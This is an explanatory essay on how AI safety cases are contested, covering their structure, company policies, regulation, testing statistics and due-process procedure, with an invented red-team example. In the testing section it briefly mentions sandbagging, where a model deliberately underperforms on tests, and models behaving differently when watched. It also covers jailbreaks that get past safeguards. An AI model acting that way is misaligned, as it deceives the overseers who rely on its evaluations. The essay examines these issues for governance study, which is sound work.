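# How developers and regulators can contest the adequacy of AI safety cases

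## What an AI safety case is and who reviews it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways have written them for decades, usually for a regulator with the power to refuse a licence. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, have taken up the idea in the past few years. Some now promise safety cases in their policies, and some publish long risk reports that serve much the same purpose.

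The AI field still has little agreed procedure for an outside expert, a government or a member of the public who thinks a developer's argument is too weak to justify releasing a model. In most cases, the developer itself decides who is right. Such a dispute concerns adequacy, meaning whether the argument and evidence are good enough to justify the decision they are meant to support. This is a narrower question than whether the system is safe, since a system may cause no harm even if the argument for it is poor, or cause an accident even if the argument is good.

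### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the standard accounts of AI safety cases, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In plainer words, these are the claim, argument, evidence and context.

The claim states an outcome, for instance that risk stays below some threshold. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing a thousand people or more reaches one in ten million. The argument consists of smaller claims that together imply the main claim, and reasons why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Evidence can be test results, expert consultations or reports from red-teamers, people who attack a system the way a real adversary would. The context specifies which model the safety case covers, with which safeguards, who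 has access to the model, and how long the case is valid. The case in Buhl and colleagues' sketch lapses once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, and the developer must then write a new safety case.

A safety case differs from a folder of test results or a checklist because it includes an argument. It has to explain why the tests show that the risk is acceptable, not just state that the developer used the best available methods. Buhl and colleagues also presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

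The practice began in the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). The reasoning was that a regulator can set safety goals, but the people who build and run a plant know best how to meet them, so they should choose how and justify their choice. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail accident, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

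There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues favour them, but concede that industries adopt them on face validity and that, without the right attitude, safety cases become mere paperwork. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found this problem. This is much of the reason it matters how people contest a safety case, since the writer of a bad one faces few consequences if nobody can challenge it.

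### The parties

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. In the nuclear industry the regulator reviews the case and makes the decision, but in frontier AI the developer often does all three.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and one designated officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" inside the company, which must find the remaining risk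 acceptable before an external release.

A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developer. Some public bodies that test AI models are not regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examines frontier models with their developers' cooperation but cannot order the developers to do anything.

An independent evaluator is an outside body that examines a developer's models or its safety argument and reports its own view. Anthropic's terms are one example of what independence might require. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers may not have close personal ties there, and its survival should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewer receives a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But Anthropic selects the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval,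 and the reviewer has no veto. A review is required only if the Trust requests one or if the report meets two conditions: it covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and it withholds so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions.

Another group is the affected public, such as a hospital whose records an attacker encrypts, and the hospital's patients. Habli and colleagues count the general public among the audience for a safety case, but in practice the public is badly placed to use one. Buhl and colleagues warn that safety cases may be long, technical and only partly published, which makes it hard for third parties to check even whether a regulator has reviewed them properly.

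### What exists for AI in December 2026

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation nonprofit METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Each policy is a plan for a whole company, whereas a safety case concerns a particular system. Only some of the policies lead to anything like a safety case.

Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The company's current framework calls for one whenever a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. One such level concerns a model's ability to help with high-impact cyberattacks.

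Anthropic mostly uses the term "risk report". In February 2026 it committed to publishing these reports, and it now does so every three to six months. The August 2026 *Risk Report* has the basic structure of a safety case. It addresses misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) through eight numbered claims, several of them split into sub-claims, and then lists limitations. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The numbering lets critics point to the exact claim they reject, but they still depend on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they largely rely on self-reporting.

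As of early December 2026, developers can release a frontier model in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union without a regulator first accepting a safety case.

California comes closest among the American states with a law already in force. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, and regularly send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements or unreported incidents. Private citizens cannot sue over these violations, and no official has to approve a release. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an approach in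 which the state trusts companies to manage risk and disclose their evidence, and equips government bodies to check their claims. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. The bills in Congress had not yet become law as of November, according to Tam's *United States*.

Compliance with federal AI policy is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and that on September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations, but not to wait for permission before releasing models.

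On November 18, 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which notes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company safety assessments differ. In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a model report, which sets out a model's serious risks and the reasons for judging them acceptable. The Office can follow up, but developers can release the model without waiting for its approval.

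The decision whether to release a model remains largely the company's. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may have been wise, but it was decided by the same people who would have approved the release.

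### An invented example

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, wants to release a model that programs well enough to be useful in a cyberattack. In its safety case, Larkfield claims that attackers cannot get serious help with cyberattacks from the model. It supports this with two smaller claims, that safeguards block such requests and that monitoring catches the rest early enough for staff to close the account before harm follows. These claims cover access through Larkfield's own website and programming interface, where the safeguards are always on.

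The evidence is a red-team exercise in which hired testers made 2,000 attempts to get help with an attack. The safeguards blocked 1,970. Monitoring flagged 27 of the 30 that got through and missed 3.

People can disagree with Larkfield in four different ways.

A critic may dispute the facts of the exercise as Larkfield reports them. An evaluator who reads the logs might find that some "blocked" conversations contained working attack code, given out piece by piece, or that the flags were raised a day late. These disputes are in principle the easiest to settle, because the parties can read the logs or rerun the test. However, a critic who has access only to the published summary can't do either.

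In a dispute over **inference**, everyone accepts the numbers but disagrees about what follows from them. Larkfield points out that 3 failures in 2,000 attempts is 0.15 percent. A critic replies that real attackers do not stop after one attempt. Suppose an attacker faces no penalty for blocked attempts, and Larkfield closes an account at the first flag. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually break through. Monitoring missed 3 of 30 breakthroughs, so the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of going unnoticed. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one unnoticed success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, if the accounts are independent. Thirty breakthroughs is also a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 2 to 27 percent.

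Both 0.15 and 65 percent come from the same test. Which one matters depends on how attackers behave, which the test did not measure. Google DeepMind's framework contains the same kind of step. In its example, a model's refusal rate and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) may together imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. Most of the argument in such a case depends on whether the measurements support that conclusion.

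**Acceptable risk.** Suppose the parties agree that a handful of criminals each year will get real help from the model. Larkfield may think this tolerable because the model also helps many more programmers find and fix flaws. The companies' policies allow that kind of reasoning. Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, and Google DeepMind considers whether other public models already offer similar help with weaker safeguards. The hospital may disagree, because it carries the risk and may get little of the benefit. More red-teaming will not resolve this disagreement. A numerical threshold like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch would at least make it visible, whereas the word "serious" in Larkfield's claim hides it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, but at present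 Larkfield would make this decision itself.

**Coverage.** Larkfield's case could be sound for the risks it covers and still leave out the largest danger. It does not address theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without safeguards. It also omits misuse by Larkfield's own staff before release and attacks that the model might carry out without being asked. Developers do limit their assessments in this way. Google DeepMind, for example, requires its assessment of safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it considers ordinary controls such as background checks enough to deal with insiders.

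Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that frontier AI safety cases generally cover too little of a system's life. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and runs until the system is retired. AI developers, they argue, mostly justify a release by testing the finished model and finding no problem. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not only because of test flights. On this view, Larkfield should explain in its case why it trained a model with these skills and what it did during training to limit them. This seems right as a description of good practice, but a case that covers everything from first design to retirement takes longer to write and much longer to review, and a developer can fairly answer that any case has to stop somewhere.

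In practice, objections tend to mix different kinds of disagreement. "The red team was too weak" might mean that the testers lacked the qualifications Larkfield reported, or that their failures reveal little about more skilled attackers. Buhl and colleagues say that one benefit of a safety case is that it helps people locate such disagreements. People who mistake one kind for another can waste a great deal of work. For example, if Larkfield repeated its exercise with 20,000 attempts and got the same rates, someone who thinks that even a handful of assisted criminals is too many would have no reason to change their mind.

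## What counts as adequate, and who has to prove it

A safety case is adequate for a decision if its argument and evidence, at the time of the decision, support its claim strongly enough to justify going ahead. The support needed depends on the decision. Larkfield's red-team exercise might be enough to justify giving the model to fifty vetted security firms, but fall well short of what would justify publishing the weights. *Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, applies the same idea to nuclear plants. Early in the design, a safety case can consist mostly of claims and statements of intent, but by the time the plant operates it needs fully developed arguments and evidence.

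A safety case can be adequate even if the system it covers is unsafe. Larkfield could test its model carefully and reason well from the results, and a hospital could still be attacked through a weakness that no competent tester would have found. The attack would be a good reason to reopen the case, but an investigator would still have to ask what Larkfield could have known at the time.

Adequacy also differs from the truth of the conclusion, which is usually narrower than "the system is safe". Larkfield concludes only that attackers cannot get serious help through its website and programming interface. That could be true while the system is unsafe, because a thief could copy the weights. It could also be true when the evidence for it is poor. If the testers had accidentally attacked last year's model, their results would be almost no evidence about the new one, even if the new one happened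 to be just as hard to break. A reviewer could therefore reject the case without claiming that its conclusion is false.

A complete safety case is not necessarily an adequate one. When the British offshore rules were new, Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* described a two-stage assessment, in which officials checked that a safety case contained enough information to assess before they assessed it in detail. Completeness is only one of the nine qualities ONR lists for an adequate safety case. Others include accuracy, verifiable evidence and balance, which means that the operator acknowledges weaknesses and uncertainty as well as strengths. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod review, recalled that the outsourced safety case for the aircraft "produced a large amount of paper". The Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s,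 and pipes at 400 degrees ran through the bottom of its fuselage.

### The defence standard and the AI literature

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires contractors to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. On an ordinary reading, each adjective rules out a different failure. A case is not valid if its conclusion does not follow from the evidence, even if every test result is correct. If reviewers cannot follow the argument, they cannot tell whether it is valid. A clear, valid argument may still rest on too little evidence to be compelling.

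The standard also requires diverse evidence, so that one flawed test does not invalidate the whole argument. Contractors must do engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. If Larkfield's testers were too unskilled to break weak safeguards, their failure to break in gives a reviewer very little reason to think the safeguards are strong.

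The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for project staff, ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, come first. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate from the evidence, come second, and arguments that depend on expert judgement come last. Most of the important steps in an AI safety case are inductive or depend on expert judgement. Larkfield extrapolates from 2,000 attempts to all future attackers, and relies on judgement when it assumes its testers resemble real criminals.

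AI researchers have borrowed the defence definition but left out the adjectives that specify how good the argument must be. Buhl and colleagues cite the 2007 edition of the defence standard, but their own definition requires only a structured argument with some evidence behind it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), another founding work of the AI literature, defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

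Feakins and colleagues think the departures from established practice concern much more than wording. Advocates of AI safety cases appeal to the method's use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this appeal fails unless the advocates also adopt those industries' techniques. They complain, for example, that AI developers start too late, with a finished model. They also point to a published template in which a claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. Another proposal splits the safety case by stage, with a separate one for pretraining, although decisions at one stage affect risks at the next. They also object to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that successful arguments could become fixed standards, because safety engineers expect to keep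 revising a safety case.

Another criticism is about which harms count. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known training flaw, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale, and who decides.

The missing argument seems the most serious of these faults, since critics can hardly dispute an inference that nobody wrote down. The complaint about fixed standards is weaker, because Feakins and colleagues themselves recommend industry standards for particular AI hazards, modelled on those for cars. Their sample safety case, which covers deceptive models and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, is only an illustration, so it remains unclear how well the full method would work on a frontier model.

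### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the question stays unresolved. The standard of proof determines how strongly a claim must be supported before it is accepted. Offshore, the operator carries the burden. According to HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, the operator of a new production installation must submit a safety case for acceptance before the installation can run. If officials remain unconvinced, the platform stays idle. With frontier AI, the developer can usually release the model while outsiders remain unconvinced, so in practice the burden falls on whoever wants to stop it. (A rule about what happens when a regulator misses its deadline also allocates the burden, though it may look like an administrative detail.)

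The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know the most about the system, they gain from its release, and the harm may be irreversible.

**Knowledge.** Larkfield has the training records, the logs and the staff who built the safeguards. One objection is that developers don't understand their models very well either, and that outsiders are sometimes better at assessing them. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that for many or most frontier companies, the best available third parties have stronger expertise than the likely internal teams. But that expertise is of limited use without access, which the developer controls. If critics had to prove danger, Larkfield would do best by running few tests and sharing little. Requiring Larkfield to prove safety makes missing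 evidence count against the company, which could have produced it. A law compelling disclosure instead would help, but it wouldn't provide results from tests that Larkfield chose not to run.

Larkfield earns money from the release, while much of the harm would fall on others. The benefits would also reach others, including programmers who would use the model to fix security flaws, and a regulator has a bias of its own, because the public will blame it for an accident more readily than for a delay. These points bear mainly on the standard of proof, which should take account of what would be lost through a wrong refusal. Larkfield is still the party with the motive and the money to assemble the argument for release, and the hospital has no comparable budget for assembling the argument against it.

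**Irreversibility.** A developer can release a refused model later, after more tests, but nobody can bring back people who died in an attack. The objection is that most releases are partly reversible, since the developer can switch off access, and that some delays cannot be undone, because a less careful rival may take the market in the meantime or criminals may exploit a flaw that the model would have helped to fix. The premise is therefore strong for published weights, which nobody can recall, and much weaker for a monitored service with a few hundred users, although switching off that service does not erase attack code that users have already saved.

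The premises make a good case for deciding against the developer when the evidence is evenly balanced, at least where a bad release could do severe and lasting harm. Established regulators go further and leave responsibility with the operator even after approval. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, project staff keep their safety responsibilities even when they comply with a regulator. ONR likewise holds that the legal duty to produce an adequate case stays with the operator.

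### How sure the decision-maker has to be

None of this fixes the standard of proof. A simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system is unsafe. Let *H* be the cost of wrongly accepting an unsafe system, and *B* the cost of wrongly refusing a safe one. Accepting has an expected cost of *pH*. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, because refusal is a mistake only if the system was safe. Accepting is better when

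*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it would be 50 percent, roughly the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If *H* were 999, it would be 0.1 percent.

People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the decision. Suppose Larkfield counts only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on strangers, so its *H* is 9.9 and its threshold is about 9 percent. If both Larkfield and the hospital put the probability at 5 percent, Larkfield will want to release the model and the hospital will want it to wait, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The loss from refusing matters just as much. If refusal means a month's delay instead of a permanent ban, *B* might fall from 1 to 0.1, which would lower the threshold to about 0.1 percent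 for someone who counts all the harm.

The calculation simplifies by treating safety as yes or no, putting lives and lost revenue on a single scale, and leaving out the options of testing further or releasing to fewer people. It also handles the worst risks poorly. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there is even a negligible chance of human extinction, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. The threshold is then zero, which no safety case could meet.

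They turn to the British principle that operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this principle, an operator can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If Larkfield puts the risk at 0.8 percent but could halve it with a week's work, it passes the 1 percent threshold but still has more to do under ALARP. ALARP is not a very convincing way out of the infinity problem, though, because if the harm is infinite, no expense is disproportionate to reducing its probability. The defence standard instead treats some of the worst risks as intolerable, which means they must be reduced whatever the cost, but somebody still has to decide how bad a risk must be to count as intolerable.

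Few decision-makers state a number for *p* or for the threshold, which leaves whoever judges the case a lot of discretion. A regulator that asks only for an "adequate" case can respond to new kinds of evidence, but a government that wants a particular model released can also pressure it to find the case adequate. A standard written down beforehand makes such pressure easier to see.

### What a clean test can prove

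The 1 percent threshold concerns the probability that the system is unsafe. Tests usually measure something else, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose Larkfield repairs its safeguards and wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks now succeed. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance that *n* independent attempts would all fail is 0.99ⁿ. Larkfield needs this chance to be at most 5 percent:

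0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that attempts to cause a failure succeed less than 1 time in 100. It needs 299 attempts with no success, or 473 if the test plan allows for one. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 attempts with no success, and for a rate below one in a million, about 3 million. Testing alone is therefore impractical for very rare failures, which is one reason to demand an argument as well.

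Even 299 attempts without a safeguard failure would not show that the probability of an unsafe system is below 1 percent, because that probability depends partly on what the reviewer believed beforehand. Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds between safeguards that never fail and safeguards that fail 1 percent of the time, and considers the second kind unsafe. After 299 attempts without a failure, the probability of the unsafe kind is still about 4.7 percent. It takes 458 such attempts to bring it below 1 percent, and more if the reviewer initially thought the unsafe kind was more likely.

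Nor is a success rate below 1 percent necessarily safe, since a persistent attacker can keep trying, as in Larkfield's first exercise.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent and that the test resembles real use. Real attacks violate both assumptions. Attackers learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. They also copy one another, so once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can succeed with it within hours. Dependence can sometimes help the defender, since a person who sends the same blocked prompt 500 times will probably keep failing. But nobody can tell from the test results how to correct the figures for these effects.

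Testers also repeat themselves. If Larkfield's 299 attempts were variations on 15 techniques, and variations of the same technique tend to fail together, the test is closer to a sample of 15. A clean result would then show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 18 percent of such techniques work. The techniques that matter most are the ones the testers did not think of. When the risk is misalignment, the model may also behave differently under test. Redwood Research notes that third parties generally cannot rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because they know too little about how the company trained its models.

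### Engineering hazards and adversaries

Some AI safety researchers conclude that safety cases are the wrong model for AI. They argue that the method developed around machines such as aircraft, which have many parts that engineers can understand and test. The difficulty with such machines is managing that complexity and keeping failure rates low under realistic conditions. In AI, the dangers that most concern developers involve an adversary that looks for weak points, either a person misusing the model or the model itself. The model is also closer to a single black box than to an assembly of well-understood parts.

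One reply is that a safety case can include the adversary. Larkfield could claim that an attacker with a stated budget and level of skill would not succeed within a stated time, and argue that its red team was stronger than that attacker. The defence standard already requires contractors to consider intentional unauthorised electronic interference as a possible cause of failure. Still, Feakins and colleagues, who are among the strongest defenders of traditional methods, accept that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and cite earlier work that found practical difficulties in moving from one to the other.

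Another reply starts from the burden of proof. If nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a capable and possibly hostile model is safe, decision-makers need to know that about the technology, and it is not a good reason to stop asking for the argument.

The objection seriously weakens the case for relying on failure rates, because a rate measured against random faults or a tired red team is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will achieve. It is a weaker argument against requiring developers to set out their claims and reasons. That requirement may be even more useful when the reasons are shaky.

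### One-sided reasoning

Redwood Research also argues that writing a safety case harms its writers' judgement. Researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. The company will want the document to make it look good, and very probably would not stop even if its staff could not write a good safety case. Redwood Research would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, and that need not state a level of risk.

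The post also gives the main counterargument. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. If the public expects a safety case, sparse evidence means the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. The conclusion may instead be that there is no compelling sign of danger if the public expects only a report on the evidence, and that sounds like permission to continue.

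Redwood Research agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. In practice, however, it expects developers to write bad safety cases, and it does not expect complaints about them to provoke strong action. It also thinks that emphasizing safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. Its post offers no data for these predictions, but they are consistent with the fact that developers mostly judge their own cases.

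Feakins and colleagues answer that this is an old complaint in their own field, where engineers call the problem "paper safety". They think it applies to safety cases done badly, as an exercise in confirmation at the end of development. Doing one properly means gathering evidence about risk from the start. The British rules are consistent with their account of good practice. In its procedure, the Ministry of Defence tells staff to challenge the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them", and accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion. ONR asks operators to identify potential weaknesses in the design and in the safety case itself.

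But written rules do not guarantee balanced reasoning. ONR announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it had replaced two older guides with a simpler one. It wants to help operators make safety cases practical tools for running a plant safely again, rather than documents written mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. The industry that invented safety cases still needs this reminder after sixty years, so AI developers are unlikely to avoid the problem just by following better instructions.

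The two sides' positions overlap. Redwood Research thinks developers should plausibly still try to write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where it would receive criticism. Anthropic's risk reports, with their numbered claims, already mix the two forms. A developer could leave out the most damaging evidence in either format, so much depends on whether critics can see what it left out.

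## What makes a dispute procedure fair and legitimate

A critic who finds a serious gap in a safety case needs somewhere to take the objection and a reason to accept the answer. Whether a dispute procedure provides these depends on its fairness, legitimacy and accuracy, which people often confuse. Fairness is about how the procedure treats the parties. Legitimacy is about why everyone bound by the outcome, including the public, should accept it even if they think it is mistaken. Accuracy is how often the decider accepts adequate safety cases and rejects inadequate ones.

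A procedure can be accurate, hear both parties, or have the authority to decide without meeting the other two conditions. If three excellent engineers read Larkfield's logs in private and ruled on its safety case without telling Larkfield or the hospital, they might be right nineteen times out of twenty, but neither party would have had a chance to speak, and nobody would have given the engineers the authority to decide.

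If Larkfield and the hospital agreed on an arbitrator who gave them equal time and the same documents but could not read code, the procedure would be fair to both of them. But its verdicts might be little better than chance, and other hospitals that face the same attackers would not have agreed to it.

After a long public debate, an elected parliament might let a minister decide such disputes alone, without hearing anyone. Citizens would have some reason to accept the decisions, because they elected the parliament that created this power and can vote it out. But Larkfield would have no chance to argue its case, and the minister might know nothing about cyberattacks.

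Some theorists would deny that the minister's decisions are legitimate. *Procedural Justice* (2004), legal scholar Lawrence Solum's article on civil disputes, holds that rights to participate are essential to the legitimacy of adjudication. It requires a procedure to aim at accuracy and to give people reasonable rights of participation, as far as is practicable. Solum's hard question is how people can be obliged to comply with a judgment that they believe, or even know, to be wrong. Criminal trials show that they sometimes can be. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* points out that we can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate while disagreeing with it.

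### The two rules of natural justice

The oldest account of a fair procedure is the two rules of natural justice in English common law. Nobody may judge their own case, and whoever decides must hear both sides first.

American law has close equivalents under the name of due process. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976) describes the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". It also lists what the Court required six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, before officials could stop someone's welfare payments. The recipient had to receive timely notice with reasons and be allowed to confront hostile witnesses, speak in person, and hire a lawyer. An impartial official had to decide solely on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the decision.

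Most release decisions in frontier AI would break the rule against judging one's own cause, because the developer usually judges its own safety case. A developer could reply that it is making a business decision, not judging a dispute, and that every manufacturer decides when its product is ready. This reply is reasonable until someone outside the company bears the risk and objects.

The main weakness of natural justice is that it protects only the parties, and it is often unclear who counts as one. If a regulator refuses Larkfield permission to release its model, Larkfield has a right to answer. If the regulator grants permission, the hospital may have no right to say anything, because the decision was not formally about it. A regulator could therefore follow both rules and hear only from developers. It may also struggle to find a decider who is both impartial and competent, because many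 of the people who understand frontier models best work for developers or depend on them for access.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and an urgent withdrawal order

The rules of natural justice do not settle how thorough a hearing must be, or whether it can come after the decision. *Mathews v. Eldridge* concerned both questions. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed the medical reports, told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended, considered his written reply and stopped the payments. He could get a hearing before an administrative law judge only after the payments stopped, and a decision took more than a year. Two lower courts held that the hearing had to come first, but the Supreme Court reversed them.

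Powell weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge would receive back pay if he won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. Doctors' reports are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty. Hearings on demand would be expensive, because most people would ask for one if their payments continued in the meantime. The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes, and their figures for the share of decisions later reversed ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted.

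The same factors apply to an urgent order to withdraw a model. Suppose a regulator believes that criminals are using Larkfield's model in an attack already under way, and wants the model offline within hours. In one respect, Larkfield may have more to lose from waiting than Eldridge did, because a later ruling in its favour will not bring back customers who have left. The risk of error depends on the regulator's evidence. If the evidence is a fragment of attack code, Larkfield might be able to establish from its logs within an afternoon that another company's model wrote it. The government's main interest is preventing harm while the parties argue.

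An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose one in five such orders would be mistaken, a one-day exchange of written arguments would catch half of these mistakes, and a mistaken withdrawal does 40 units of harm. The exchange prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 units of harm on average. But in the four cases out of five where the regulator is right, it leaves a dangerous model online for another day. If a day of exposure does 2 units of harm, waiting causes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units on average, and the regulator should hear Larkfield first. If a day does 10 units, waiting causes 8, so the regulator should issue the order and hear Larkfield immediately afterwards. A ten-day hearing that caught three quarters of the mistakes would prevent 6 units of harm, but it would cause 16 even at the lower daily rate.

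The loss from a mistaken order grows until somebody corrects the order, so it is not fixed at 40 units. A prompt hearing after the order is therefore very valuable. If Larkfield had to wait as long as Eldridge did, it might already have replaced its model by the time it won the right to sell it.

A US federal court has already considered whether the government denied an AI developer due process. In March 2026, according to Lawfare, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of the US population. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation later that month. internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic* reports that the judge thought Anthropic was likely to succeed on several claims, including its due process claim. The company had received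 no notice and no chance to respond. The dispute was not about the adequacy of a safety case, and it is separate from the government's June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In dissent, Justice Brennan called it speculative to assume that Eldridge would suffer only a limited loss. A lender had foreclosed on the family's home and creditors had repossessed the furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Officials can easily misjudge other people's losses, and Powell's approach also gives substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their own procedures are fair.

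Mashaw makes a deeper objection in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, arguing that the three factors emphasise technique over value. A purely numerical approach gives no weight to a hearing that would never change the result, though many people think they are owed an explanation and a chance to answer anyway. This matters less for a company like Larkfield than it did for Eldridge. The hospital's patients have more at stake in this objection, but the calculation counts them only as part of the government's interest and they get no hearing of their own.

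### Experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Dispute procedures also differ in who gathers the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, each side investigates and presents its own case to a neutral decider, while in an inquisitorial one the decider controls the investigation. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared the two in a series of experiments.

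In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students played attorneys in a criminal case about whether a stabbing was self-defence. The students used points, which they had been told to save, to buy facts about the case, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for a client, and part of their pay apparently depended on the verdict. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also varied whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student found were favourable.

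The partisan students investigated harder than the neutral ones only when the evidence was against them, buying about 26 facts on average compared with about 20. They also reported almost none of the facts that hurt their client, whereas the neutral students reported roughly the mix they had found.

Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would receive from both attorneys. Two neutral attorneys reproduced the original balance of evidence. Two partisans also did so when the evidence was even, but they turned a 25–75 split into about 36–64, which helped the weaker side. When a partisan was paired with a neutral attorney, the share of evidence favoring the partisan's client always rose, from 25 percent to about 33, from 50 to 60, and from 75 to 88. The judge received about the same number of different facts from every pairing.

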